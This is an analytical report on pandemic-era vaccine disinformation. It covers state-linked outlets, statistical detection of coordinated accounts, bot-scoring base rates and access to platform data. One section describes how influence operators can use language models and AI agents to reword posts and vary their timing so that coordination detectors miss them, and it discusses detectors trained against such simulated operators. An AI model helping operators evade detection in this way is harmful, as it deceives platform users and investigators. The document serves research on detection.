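On 19 January the Global Times published advice from Chinese health experts that Australia should stop approving Pfizer's vaccine and consider buying Chinese ones, which suggests a commercial motive. The motive may also have been political. According to an Associated Press report carried by Dawn, a World Health Organization team had just arrived in Wuhan, and doubts about Western vaccines could distract from criticism of China's early response.

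### What Norwegian doctors found

Norway's own officials gave mixed answers. On 18 January, Steinar Madsen of the Medicines Agency said side effects might occasionally worsen a patient's existing illness, according to Fortune (2021). Three days later, the Norwegian government's *No indication of causal relationship between COVID-19 vaccination and death* (2021) was more reassuring and noted that more than 300 people die in Norwegian nursing homes in an average week.

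The health authorities then asked four senior hospital doctors to examine the first 100 reports of deaths, which had arrived by 15 February. The patients' average age was nearly 88. Wyller, Kittang and colleagues judged in *Nursing home deaths after COVID-19 vaccination* that the vaccine had probably contributed to 10 deaths and possibly to 26. They considered a link unlikely in 59 cases and certain in none, and could not classify the other five. Even in the ten probable cases, the vaccine might have brought death forward by only days, weeks or a few months.

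These judgments were difficult. Many reports contained little clinical detail, and before discussing the cases, the paired doctors agreed on only 59 of the 95 they could classify. The 100 cases also cannot give a rate for the whole country, because about 29,400 residents had received the vaccine and many deaths soon afterwards would not have been reported. Between 2,000 and 2,500 nursing home patients probably died in Norway during those weeks, so even if the vaccine hastened all 36 of the probable and possible deaths, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the total.

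A comparison with unvaccinated people can test for a larger effect. *No Increase in Short-Term Mortality Following COVID-19 Vaccination Among Nursing Home Residents* (Bardenheier, Gravenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared 7,006 vaccinated residents of American nursing homes with unvaccinated ones over seven days and found no increase in deaths. But ten deaths among 29,400 people would correspond to only two or three among 7,006, too few for such a study to detect reliably.

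The evidence therefore supports the regulator's first statement, that side effects may have contributed to some deaths. The government's headline was too reassuring. Fars was much further from the truth when it reported on 15 January that the vaccine had killed 23 people in Norway. The Global Times was right that the deaths deserved attention, but it wrongly claimed that Western media were ignoring them.

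### Four websites that US officials tied to Russian intelligence

Some websites fell between the state broadcasters and covert campaigns like Fazze's, publishing openly under their own names but obscuring or denying their links to Russia. In March 2021 the US State Department said Russian intelligence services directed four of them, Kim (2021) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. According to VOA, American officials attributed New Eastern Outlook and Oriental Review to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service; News Front to the FSB, its domestic security service; and Rebel Inside to the GRU, its military intelligence agency.

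Three of the sites made bolder claims than the state broadcasters usually did. News Front claimed that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines caused Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis. Kim found that four of about 22,000 vaccinated people in Pfizer's trial had developed it, about as many as doctors would expect in any group that size. Oriental Review claimed that Bill Gates was using vaccines to implant tracking chips. Rebel Inside had largely stopped publishing a year earlier, before any COVID-19 vaccine was in use, so it could have contributed little to a campaign against them.

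There is little public evidence for the intelligence link. *Russian disinformation campaign working to undermine confidence in Covid-19 vaccines* (Hansler, Brown and Cole, 2021) reports that a State Department spokesperson called the finding a "joint interagency conclusion". Coffee or Die noted that the department had not provided specific evidence for it.

An earlier State Department report, the Global Engagement Center's *Pillars of Russia's Disinformation and Propaganda Ecosystem* (2020), gave evidence about New Eastern Outlook that readers could check. The Institute of Oriental Studies, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, listed the site among its periodicals, although the site's English "about" page did not mention the institute. This is good evidence of a link to a state-funded body, but not to the SVR. For News Front, the Center cited only "reported ties" to the security services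 and Kremlin funding. It did not profile the other two sites.

In April 2021, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned News Front and accused it of spreading false information about COVID-19 vaccines (U.S. Treasury, 2021). In 2022, it also sanctioned New Eastern Outlook and Oriental Review (*Treasury Sanctions Russians Bankrolling Putin and Russia-Backed Influence Actors*). It alleged that News Front's director had written articles at the request of FSB officers, and it named a financial sponsor. These allegations are more specific than the State Department's, but the Treasury did not publish the documents or testimony behind them. Outsiders can confirm what the sites published and, for New Eastern Outlook, one institutional tie, but they have to trust US intelligence for the rest.

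The sites had small followings. New Eastern Outlook had about 3,150 YouTube subscribers in June 2020, and Facebook had already suspended its page, which had 19,432 likes. Their articles could still spread through other people's groups. DFRLab's *How pro-Kremlin outlets and blogs undermine trust in foreign-made COVID vaccines* found that a Strategic Culture Foundation article about French people refusing vaccination received 6,543 engagements, with several shares in anti-vaccine communities. The US government also attributes that site to the SVR. The article's engagement was close to the figure for the Global Times story, although Global Times is much better known.

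### How RT, Moscow and Beijing replied

RT told The New York Times that critics had chosen "a cherry-picked fraction of our coverage" and that the stories contained no falsehoods. The Alliance designed its study partly to test such claims. The study only partly answers the charge of cherry-picking, because the researchers did not pick the 50 tweets themselves but did not sample them at random either. Coding a few hundred random tweets about Pfizer would have answered it fully. The Alliance largely agreed with RT about accuracy, describing Russian vaccine coverage as factual overall but often misleading.

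In March 2021, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told The Wall Street Journal that "Russian special services have nothing to do with any criticism against vaccines," according to WSVN's *Russian disinformation campaign working to undermine confidence in Covid-19 vaccines*. The public cannot test that denial without access to the American intelligence. Peskov then told reporters that Russia had never taken part in campaigns against other vaccines. This is much harder to believe, since Russian state broadcasters and the Sputnik V account had been disparaging Pfizer in public for months. He could defend it only by arguing that their posts did not amount to a campaign.

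The Chinese government seems not to have responded directly to the studies. According to the EEAS, Chinese officials and state media accused critics of spreading rumours and lies, and called even the phrase "China's vaccine diplomacy" disinformation.

DFRLab wrote that negative coverage "is not disinformation per se", because it may describe real incidents, but that a selection of rare reactions can distort people's idea of the risk. The Alliance preferred "mal-information", its term for true information that someone deliberately presents without context. Intent is hard to prove, because a single headline about a death might be careless journalism. Russia's sudden change of tone about AstraZeneca is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because it coincided with a business deal.

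### Was Western coverage measured in the same way?

The Alliance applied the same coding to a control group of international news outlets, which posted 10,255 tweets about vaccines. None of their 50 most-retweeted tweets about Sputnik V was negative. These outlets covered Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca more negatively than the Russian and Chinese vaccines. The Alliance also checked all 23 tweets about Sputnik V from RFE/RL, which the US government funds, and found that four were negative. These results are strong evidence against the claim that Western media were uniformly hostile to Sputnik V that winter. They also suggest that Pfizer got some of its bad press because it was the most prominent vaccine.

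But the control group did not represent the Western press well. The Alliance describes it as 15 accounts, though its list has 18. The list includes Al Jazeera, Turkey's TRT World and Telesur, a channel backed by Venezuela, which was buying Sputnik V, but no American newspaper. The study also began three months after Russia approved Sputnik V without large trials, so it missed much of the early criticism, and it ended just after The Lancet published favourable results. The Alliance acknowledged that the outlets were unrepresentative and that the dates probably affected the result.

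The other two studies had no Western control group. DFRLab compared how the Russian state news agency RIA covered Sputnik V and rival vaccines, and found mostly good news about Sputnik V and bad news about the others. This shows that RIA's coverage was slanted, but not whether Western agencies' coverage was too.

Counting negative tweets also cannot test the Global Times' more specific complaint that Western media publicised a death in Sinovac's trial and lost interest when it proved unrelated to the vaccine. Researchers would need to compare how the same outlets covered that death and the Norwegian ones, and check whether they reported the later findings as prominently as the original alarm in each case.

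## Finding coordination by statistics

To find hidden networks, computer scientists search millions of posts for accounts that behave too much alike to be acting independently. Studies that applied these methods to Twitter data from the pandemic found thousands of accounts that spread anti-vaccine claims at similar times. None of the studies showed that a state ran these accounts, whose most distinctive hashtags were largely about conspiracy theories and domestic politics.

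*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024, since updated for publication in 2026) reviewed 125 papers on the subject. Most of the methods compare what accounts share. Others model when accounts post and who tends to follow whom.

### Comparing what accounts share

Researchers usually start with the most active accounts, because comparing every pair is slow. A set of 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs. They list the links, hashtags, retweets or texts each selected account has shared and give each pair of these accounts a similarity score. They then discard the weak matches, use software to find clusters among the remaining accounts, and inspect the clusters by hand.

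A common score is the cosine. Each account becomes a row of numbers with one place for every link in the data, containing 1 if the account shared that link and 0 if it did not. For accounts A and B, the score is

cosine(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The score ranges from 0 for two accounts with no links in common to 1 for two with identical lists. If two accounts each shared four links, three of them in common, the top of the fraction is 3 and each square root is √4 = 2, so the score is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75.

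That seemingly high figure would be weak evidence of coordination if the three links led to front-page news about Pfizer's trial that many Twitter users were sharing. Researchers therefore often give each link a weight of log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the link. This weighting, called TF-IDF, comes from search engines, which use it to discount common words.

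In a set of 1,000 accounts, a link that 500 of them shared has a weight of about 0.7, and one that only five shared has a weight of about 5.3. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.05 if the three links that both accounts shared are the popular kind and each account's fourth link is the rare kind, and rises to 0.99 if the three are rare and the fourth is popular.

Some false matches remain after weighting. If two people share only one link each and it is the same link, they score 1 however popular that link is, because the weight cancels out. This is another reason to leave out accounts with little activity.

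Many researchers also count a match only if both accounts posted within a set time of each other, which ranged from one second to 11 days in the studies that Mannocci and colleagues reviewed. Short windows suit tightly run networks, while people who take up a topic independently post less closely together. If one window ends at noon and the next begins then, two posts made a second apart can fall in different windows and go uncounted, so some researchers use overlapping windows.

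Fazze's Instagram spam of December 2020 would have been easy to detect statistically, because its made-up hashtags would have carried a heavy weight. The influencer videos Fazze tried to buy in May 2021 were supposed to use ordinary hashtags, which would have left much less to match.

### Testing the thresholds on known campaigns

Detecting coordination statistically requires a threshold for how similar two accounts must be to count as a match. According to Mannocci and colleagues, researchers typically choose this threshold arbitrarily, and a value that suits one dataset may not suit another.

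Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested the usual thresholds on accounts that Twitter had tied to state campaigns from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. They compared these with ordinary users who had posted the same hashtags in the same periods. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random campaign account above a random ordinary one, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

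When Luceri and colleagues used thresholds from earlier studies, the average scores for five kinds of behaviour ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. For links and retweets, those studies had kept only the most similar 0.5 per cent of pairs, probably to avoid accusing innocent users. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, the scores reached only 0.52 to 0.72.

Combining all five behaviours and looking for accounts that resembled many others raised the score to 0.83. A classifier trained on labelled accounts reached 0.94, and 96 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to a campaign. Combining behaviours helps because campaigns coordinate in different ways. For example, searching for shared links found 94 per cent of the Russian accounts but only 44 per cent of the Cuban ones.

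The improved scores may still be too high. Twitter had released every tweet from the campaign accounts, but the comparison data contained at most 100 tweets per user. The Chinese data averages about 2,700 tweets for each campaign account and 46 for each ordinary one. The combined network joined two accounts if they matched on any of the five behaviours, and an account with more recorded tweets has more chances to match. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how often the two groups posted could have affected the results. The scores also depend on Twitter's labels, and Twitter did not explain how it had identified the accounts.

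### Modelling who posts after whom

Timing models can work without any text. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces one called AMDN-HAGE. Its only input is a record of which account posted each tweet, which accounts then retweeted or replied to it, and when.

The idea builds on an older model called a Hawkes process, in which every post temporarily makes other posts more likely. The rate at which account i posts at time t is

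rateᵢ(t) = μᵢ + the sum, over all earlier posts, of αᵢⱼ × κ(t − tⱼ)

Here μᵢ is how often account i posts without prompting, αᵢⱼ is how strongly a post by account j prompts it to post, and κ is a function that shrinks as time passes since account j's post. If an account normally posts once a day but nearly always posts within an hour after another account does, the α for that pair will be large.

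AMDN-HAGE replaces this fixed formula with a neural network, which can represent more complicated patterns. The software gives each account a set of initially meaningless numbers. It predicts from past activity which account will act next and when, then adjusts the numbers to assign the real sequence a higher probability. It also calculates how much each earlier action helped predict the next one, which the researchers interpret as influence.

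The software also sorts accounts with similar numbers into groups. It alternates between improving its predictions and redrawing the groups until neither changes much. It then outputs a group for each account and an estimate of influence for each pair of accounts. The researchers treat a group as suspicious if it is small or unusually tight compared with the rest.

Most accounts appear only a few times in such data, so the software has little evidence for grouping them. *VigDet* (Zhang, Sharma and Liu, 2021) therefore extends AMDN-HAGE with the assumption that accounts that often respond to the same tweets probably belong together. One version cubes the number of tweets a pair has in common, so ten count for 1,000 and two count for 8. Another counts a tweet only if the two accounts' periods of activity around it overlapped by more than 12 hours. The software then gives more weight to groupings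 that keep strongly connected accounts together.

Both teams tested their models on 2,025 Twitter accounts, of which the US Congress had identified 312 as trolls working for Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 election. AMDN-HAGE, which did not use these labels to form its groups, found 56 per cent of the trolls, and 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged were trolls. The best version of VigDet found 64 per cent of the trolls, and 92 per cent of the accounts it flagged were trolls.

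These are good results, but trolls made up 15 per cent of the test accounts. They are surely much rarer on Twitter as a whole, so a larger share of the accounts flagged there would be false alarms. The scores researchers use to identify bots have the same problem.

### What the models flagged during the pandemic

| Twitter data | Model | Accounts analysed | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, March to July 2020 | AMDN-HAGE | 119,298 | About 9,200, in two groups |
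| Vaccines, December 2020 to April 2021 | AMDN-HAGE | About 205,000 | About 11,000, in two groups |
| Vaccines | VigDet | About 31,000 | About 8,000 |

The first analysis covers the months before any country had approved a vaccine. (The paper gives the year as 2021, evidently by mistake, since its sample tweets mention Donald Trump's 2020 campaign.) The larger of the two groups had about 5,500 accounts and used hashtags such as #NoMasks, #NoVaccine and the Spanish #NoALaVacuna, along with slogans from the QAnon conspiracy movement. Typical tweets called the pandemic a hoax or accused Bill Gates of profiting from it.

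The smaller group's distinctive hashtags, by contrast, included #Resist, a slogan of American liberals who opposed Trump. Sharma and colleagues found no link between these political hashtags and disinformation. Yet Twitter had suspended about 12 per cent of the accounts in each group, compared with 7.5 per cent of all accounts in the data. The model seems to have detected intense political activity on opposing sides.

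Sharma and colleagues also checked their data for accounts that Twitter had tied to states. They found 81, and their percentages imply that only about ten were in the two suspicious groups, so the model classed around 70 known state-backed accounts as normal. Choosing the same number of accounts (9,200) at random would have caught about six. Nearly all the accounts the model flagged had no known connection to a state.

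The same model produced similar results for vaccine tweets. *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (Sharma, Zhang and Liu, 2021) identified two suspicious groups, both of which posted misinformation about vaccines. One promoted the "Great Reset", a theory that world leaders had planned the pandemic to take control of the economy. The other said that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon, a claim the Chinese government had no obvious reason to spread.

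The researchers found that one pair of flagged accounts had retweeted identical content from two different sources, one from NVICLoeDown and the other from CaliVaxChoice. They thought the posts looked like part of a coordinated network. That may be true, but campaign groups often give their supporters the same text to share, and the name CaliVaxChoice suggests a group campaigning openly in California.

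The researchers acknowledged that the results included false positives. They also chose to have the software look for three groups, one of them for normal accounts, because a measure of how well the groups separated improved most at three. The measure was highest at ten groups, so another team might have reported a different number of suspicious networks from the same tweets.

VigDet's result is the hardest to accept as a count of coordinated accounts. VigDet flagged more than a quarter of the accounts, although Zhang and colleagues assume that coordinated accounts are a small minority. Networks of that size exist, such as Spamouflage, but Fazze's had only a few hundred accounts. VigDet seems more likely to have found a community of people with similar opinions.

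The flagged accounts' tweets support this explanation. Their hashtags included #plandemic2020, #masksdontwork and #trudeaumustgo, a demand for Canada's prime minister to resign. National and local governments set the rules on masks and lockdowns, so people who opposed them had domestic reasons to post. Of the six tweets that Zhang and colleagues present as representative, two seem to come from people who wanted vaccines sooner. One complains that vaccination in Scotland is "agonisingly slow", and the other urges Canada's opposition leader to attack the government over the shortage of vaccines.

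The choice of data may have made such people more prominent. Zhang and colleagues describe their tweets as a random 1 per cent sample, and they removed accounts that appeared in it fewer than five times. If the sample was random, an account would typically have needed about 500 posts to appear five times. People who post that often about vaccines are unusual, even if nobody pays them.

Of the news links that the flagged accounts shared, 55 per cent led to unreliable or conspiracy sites, compared with 23 per cent for the other accounts. This difference is useful evidence about what the flagged accounts read, but it doesn't show that anyone organised them. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating VigDet's results as "any basis or evidence for any decision, judgement or announcement", and recommend using VigDet only to choose accounts for human investigators to examine.

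### Similar behaviour without a campaign

In the test on Russian trolls, researchers could count the models' mistakes because they knew which accounts were trolls. Nobody has such a list for the pandemic tweets, so the researchers judged the groups by their hashtags, their news sources and whether Twitter had suspended their accounts. But people who believe the same conspiracy theory will use the same hashtags and read the same websites without instructions. Twitter also suspended accounts for many reasons, including ordinary spam.

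Timing can also mislead. When Norway reported deaths among vaccinated nursing home patients in January 2021, people who distrusted vaccines had an obvious reason to post about them that day. A model based only on which accounts posted and when could misclassify their shared reaction to the news as influence on one another. Software set to divide accounts into three groups will normally return three groups, even if nobody has coordinated anything.

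Some coordination involves no deception. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve large numbers of tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa, then stayed away. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Mannocci and colleagues point out that activists, fans and public agencies responding to emergencies also coordinate.

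Platforms can disagree about the same network. Google and Twitter removed Spamouflage accounts for being part of an influence campaign, while Reddit considered the material one-sided and of poor quality but not a violation of its rules. A similarity score cannot settle that disagreement. Identifying a sponsor also requires other evidence, such as login records or contracts.

### Are states cooperating, or is it chance?

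Researchers can reduce these errors by measuring how similar ordinary people are when they discuss the same subject. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues used this method in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) to test a claim by Wang and colleagues that covert accounts from thirteen states had interacted with one another deliberately. Some states' accounts did appear connected. Accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns, for example, retweeted and replied to accounts from Qatar's, but ordinary people who follow the same regional disputes also interact in this way.

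Pantè and colleagues used data on 26 campaigns from 16 countries, along with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They gave each account a score for its attention to another state's campaign:

score = (S / T) × (S / P)

S is the number of times the account retweeted the other campaign, T is the account's total number of retweets, and P is the number of original posts the campaign produced. They scored replies in the same way. An account that gives five of its ten retweets to a campaign with 100 posts scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. One that gives 50 of its 1,000 retweets to a campaign with 10,000 posts scores 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025. The second account retweeted the campaign ten times as often, but its score is a hundred times lower because its total retweets and the campaign's posts are each a hundred times higher.

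The researchers then tested whether campaign accounts tended to score higher than ordinary users, and made similar comparisons for shared links, hashtags, retweets and texts. About ten of the 197 tests could be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so the researchers also applied a stricter standard. No pair of countries met either standard.

The p-value for retweets between the Qatari accounts and the Egyptian and Emirati ones was 0.49, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear about half the time even if campaign accounts behaved just like ordinary users. The lowest p-value the researchers listed for any pair, 0.39 for Armenia and Russia, was also far from significant.

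In the 2023 study, Luceri and Pantè suggested that a map of campaign accounts showed possible collaboration between states. In this paper, which they also worked on, they used a comparison group and found no evidence of collaboration. The result fits the Alliance for Securing Democracy's finding that Russian and Chinese official accounts rarely mentioned each other's vaccines.

Pantè and colleagues could not rule out cooperation that leaves no trace on Twitter, such as an agreement between two ministries. They had comparison data for only some of the known campaigns, and they acknowledged that choosing ordinary users by hashtag may sometimes have captured too broad or too narrow a conversation.

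The pandemic studies reported no comparable test for their suspicious groups. The researchers could have run AMDN-HAGE on tweets about a subject no state was likely to care about, or on the vaccine tweets with their times shuffled, and counted how many accounts it still flagged. If it flagged thousands, the original result would be weak evidence of coordination. Mannocci and colleagues say the field lacks well-defined baselines of this kind.

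### Language models and text matching

Copied text used to expose campaigns. Graphika, for example, connected four Spamouflage pages partly because they had posted a saying with the same typo. Exact text matching is now easy to defeat because an operator with a language model can have every account make the same point in different words, or in another language, with almost no extra effort.

Comparing meanings might recover some of the lost evidence. Software can represent sentences as numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of discussions on the messaging app Telegram, includes a test of how much coordination this method can detect after paraphrase and translation.

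Comparing the meanings of posts may not be enough by itself. Luceri and colleagues did this with multilingual software on tweets from 2020 and earlier, before language models were widely available. Text was the weakest of their five signals, scoring 0.47 with the usual threshold and 0.52 with the best one. Many people say similar things about the news, so accounts with similar messages may not be working together.

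Rewording a post doesn't change when an account posts or whom it answers. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) call methods based on content or networks "increasingly brittle" and instead identify accounts by the sequence of their actions. In tests on Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, their method lost accuracy more gradually under simulated evasion. But these accounts came from an older campaign, and operators who now use AI agents can tell them to vary their timing as well as their wording.

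*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) addresses that possibility by training a detector against simulated operators. The simulated operators choose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model writes it. The detector can flag an account, pass it or wait for more evidence. The operators and the detector are trained in turn against each other, which exposes the detector to tactics that are absent from archived campaigns, but only to those the designers allowed the simulated operators to use.

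Language models can also help detect campaigns more directly. Mannocci and colleagues describe a system by Kanakaris and colleagues that converts a map of retweets into text and uses a language model to classify whether it shows a coordinated disinformation campaign. Other researchers use language models to simulate both ordinary and coordinated users. These simulations provide a complete list of the coordinated accounts, which the pandemic data lacked.

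A detector that works on simulated people may fail on real ones. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordinated patterns do not always come from manipulation, so a realistic simulation also needs simulated people who act alike for innocent reasons. It is not yet clear whether language models will help campaign operators or investigators more.

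### What data researchers can get in 2026

All the pandemic studies described here used Twitter's data service, which was then free to researchers. Twitter, now called X, ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and now charges for most data. Luceri and colleagues took their ordinary users from an existing collection built with Twitter's academic search service, which has also closed. Comparing a new campaign with ordinary users is now harder and more expensive for researchers.

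Facebook and Instagram data are also harder to get. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. Researchers need approval to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, and must do much of their analysis inside a controlled online system.

The European Union, by contrast, is widening researchers' access to platform data. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms that about 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, X and TikTok among the companies covered, and notes that the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026. These platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, officially vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data, which could include information about who saw a post.

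X has resisted the transparency rules in the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission fined it 120 million euros in late 2025 for breaking them, and in July 2026 accepted its plan to correct the violations, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the plan covers researchers' access to data. X has six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), so the deadline falls in January 2027. Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will support him in the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

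Even if X complies, the European rules will help researchers study only some of the campaigns described here, because their research must concern risks within the EU. A project on Fazze's offers to French and German influencers would probably qualify, but one on the American messages to Filipinos might not.

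## How much of the vaccine conversation came from bots and trolls

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of COVID-19 vaccine posts that came from bots and trolls. Researchers usually estimate it with software that scores each account for signs of automation. In a study of Spanish-language hashtags, such software classed fewer than one in ten accounts as bots, and those accounts received about one in twenty of the likes and retweets. Much higher figures circulated during the pandemic. The claim that bots produced more than half of all tweets about the virus came from a press release about unpublished research.

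### Russian trolls and 253 tweets

A study published in August 2018 led many people to expect bots and Russian trolls in any argument about vaccines. David Broniatowski of George Washington University and colleagues analysed 1,793,690 tweets from July 2014 to September 2017, according to *Weaponized Health Communication*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the study. They examined whether bots and trolls posted about vaccines more often than ordinary users, and which side the bots and trolls took.

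Broniatowski and colleagues identified the Russian trolls from records that news outlets had already published. According to MedCity News (2018), NBC News had published more than 200,000 tweets from known troll accounts that Twitter had deleted, and the news site Recode had listed 2,752 such accounts. The trolls worked for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose accounts other researchers later used to test coordination models. To label bots, the researchers used earlier academic work and scoring software. They separated "content polluters", which spread malware and unsolicited advertising, from more sophisticated bots.

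All three kinds of account tweeted about vaccines more often than average users. The trolls did so 22 times as often, according to Newser. Content polluters leaned against vaccination, perhaps because alarming claims attract clicks, but the trolls posted on both sides. Of their tweets with the hashtag #VaccinateUS, 43 per cent favoured vaccination, 38 per cent opposed it and 19 per cent were neutral. Some of the trolls' supportive tweets were hostile, including one that Relias Media reprinted: "You can't fix stupidity. Let them die from measles, and I'm for #vaccination!"

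Broniatowski and colleagues concluded that the trolls wanted to promote discord and make a settled question look like an even debate. That is plausible, since many of the tweets tied vaccination to freedom and constitutional rights. But Broniatowski also told Relias Media that intent could not be determined from the data, which recorded only behaviour. The trolls may have tweeted about vaccines partly because they were playing invented characters, who would need opinions on whatever their supposed friends were discussing. A later study of 2,689 Internet Research Agency accounts found nine types of character, from fake Black Lives Matter activists to fake Trump supporters, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

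Broniatowski and colleagues found only 253 tweets with the hashtag, Maryland Today reported, or fewer than two a week on average. Trolls can mention vaccines 22 times as often as ordinary users and still do so rarely. If ordinary users mention vaccines in one tweet out of 10,000, trolls would mention them in 22 out of 10,000.

The count of 253 leaves out any vaccine tweets the trolls posted without the hashtag. *Vaccine misinformation types and properties in Russian troll tweets* analysed 1,959 troll tweets, of which 43 per cent contained misinformation about personal dangers. Even 1,959 would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 2.8 million tweets in the Annenberg study, although the two teams may not have used the same collection.

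Broniatowski suggested that malicious actors might be producing "a significant portion of the online discourse about vaccines", although nobody could know exactly how many tweets came from bots and trolls, according to George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018). But he told Fortune (2018) that #VaccinateUS was "the anatomy of a failed information campaign", because most users seemed to have ignored it.

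The second description fits the Russian trolls much better. The first could still be true of other accounts, since those the researchers could not identify as human or automated were more polarised and more anti-vaccine than average. Kbaier, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, point out that the researchers assumed how ordinary users would respond to the messages without investigating it.

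### How software scores an account

The best-known bot detector is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) explains how it works. Its developers start with tens of thousands of accounts already labelled as bot or human. The software converts each account into more than a thousand measurements, called features, which cover its profile, contacts, posting times, and the language and mood of its tweets. It then learns which combinations of features distinguish the labelled bots from the labelled people.

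To score a new account, Botometer collects its public profile and hundreds of its tweets and mentions, and calculates the same features. A score near 0 means the account resembles the human examples, and a score near 1 means it resembles the bots. The researcher then chooses a cut-off and counts every account above it as a bot. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer people but misses more bots.

BotHunter, a similar tool from Carnegie Mellon University, uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts accounts using a series of simple tests, such as whether an account is new or has few followers. BotHunter's developers drew on well-documented bot activity, including a 2017 attack on DFRLab.

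These tools measure how closely an account resembles their training examples. They can miss a new kind of bot or flag a person with a new account who tweets all day. Accounts that a person and a program run together are particularly hard to classify. Botometer cannot score an account that Twitter has suspended, so a study may miss some of the most obvious bots. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, which studies Twitter bots during the pandemic, states that bot detection "is by no means an exact science".

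### When most of the flagged accounts are innocent

Even an accurate bot test will wrongly flag many people when bots are rare. Suppose 10 per cent of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a test is right 90 per cent of the time for both bots and people. It will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 bots, along with 9,000 of the 90,000 people. Half the flagged accounts will belong to people, and a researcher who counts every flagged account as a bot will report that 18 per cent of the accounts are bots.

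The general formula is

share of flagged accounts that are bots = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the true share of bots, s is the share of bots that the test catches, and f is the share of people that it wrongly flags.

The problem is much worse for state-run accounts. If they make up 0.1 per cent of the 100,000, there are only 100 of them. A test with the same accuracy will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990 other accounts, so more than 99 per cent of the accounts it flags will not be state-run. Even this example overstates what bot detectors can do, because it assumes that the test recognises state-run accounts. Botometer and BotHunter are designed to detect automation, and many state-run accounts have human operators.

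Better detection software helps only up to a point, because false flags can outnumber correct ones when the target accounts are rare. According to Ferrara, Tweet Bot or Not's developers report that the tool correctly classifies 93.5 per cent of bots and 95.3 per cent of other accounts. If 10 per cent of accounts were bots, about 69 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be bots. If it were equally accurate at identifying the 100 state-run accounts, only about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

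A researcher who knows a test's error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

In the first example this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, the right answer. In practice, the error rates are estimated from labelled test accounts, which may not resemble the accounts arguing about vaccines.

### English tweets about the first vaccinations

The largest of the vaccine studies, *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* (Blane, Bellutta and Carley, 2022), covers the weeks around the first Pfizer injections in Britain and the United States. It uses about 3.8 million English tweets from 1 to 7 December 2020, 8 to 10 December, and 25 to 31 January 2021. The researchers scored the accounts with BotHunter and counted those at 75 per cent or above as bots, accepting that they would miss some bots.

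To determine each account's stance, the researchers labelled a set of hashtags as pro- or anti-vaccine. Their software gave the same label to accounts that used those hashtags, then spread the labels to other hashtags and accounts. In all three periods, bots made up a larger share of the anti-vaccine accounts than of the pro-vaccine accounts.

That does not mean most bots opposed vaccination, because accounts labelled pro-vaccine outnumbered those labelled anti-vaccine by about six to one in the first period, four to one in the second and 22 to one in the third. By late January, anti-vaccine bots could have outnumbered pro-vaccine bots only if bots were more than 22 times as common among anti-vaccine accounts as among pro-vaccine ones. The systematic review *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* cites research in which 77 per cent of the bots were pro-vaccine and mostly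 retweeted accounts that agreed with them.

Blane and colleagues ranked accounts by influence rather than calculating the bots' share of engagement. Among the 100 anti-vaccine accounts whose posts others shared most, they found 15 bots in the first period, 16 in the second and four in the third. They also found as many as 24 bots among the 100 anti-vaccine accounts that ranked highest for two-way contact, such as mentioning and retweeting one another. They took this as evidence that users were interacting with bots, but some of those users may have been bots themselves.

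Several of the most prominent bots promoted vaccines or distributed news. Before the first injections, three of the ten accounts with the most two-way contact in the whole conversation were bots that amplified pro-vaccine messages. In the second period, the top ten included one of these bots and two news bots.

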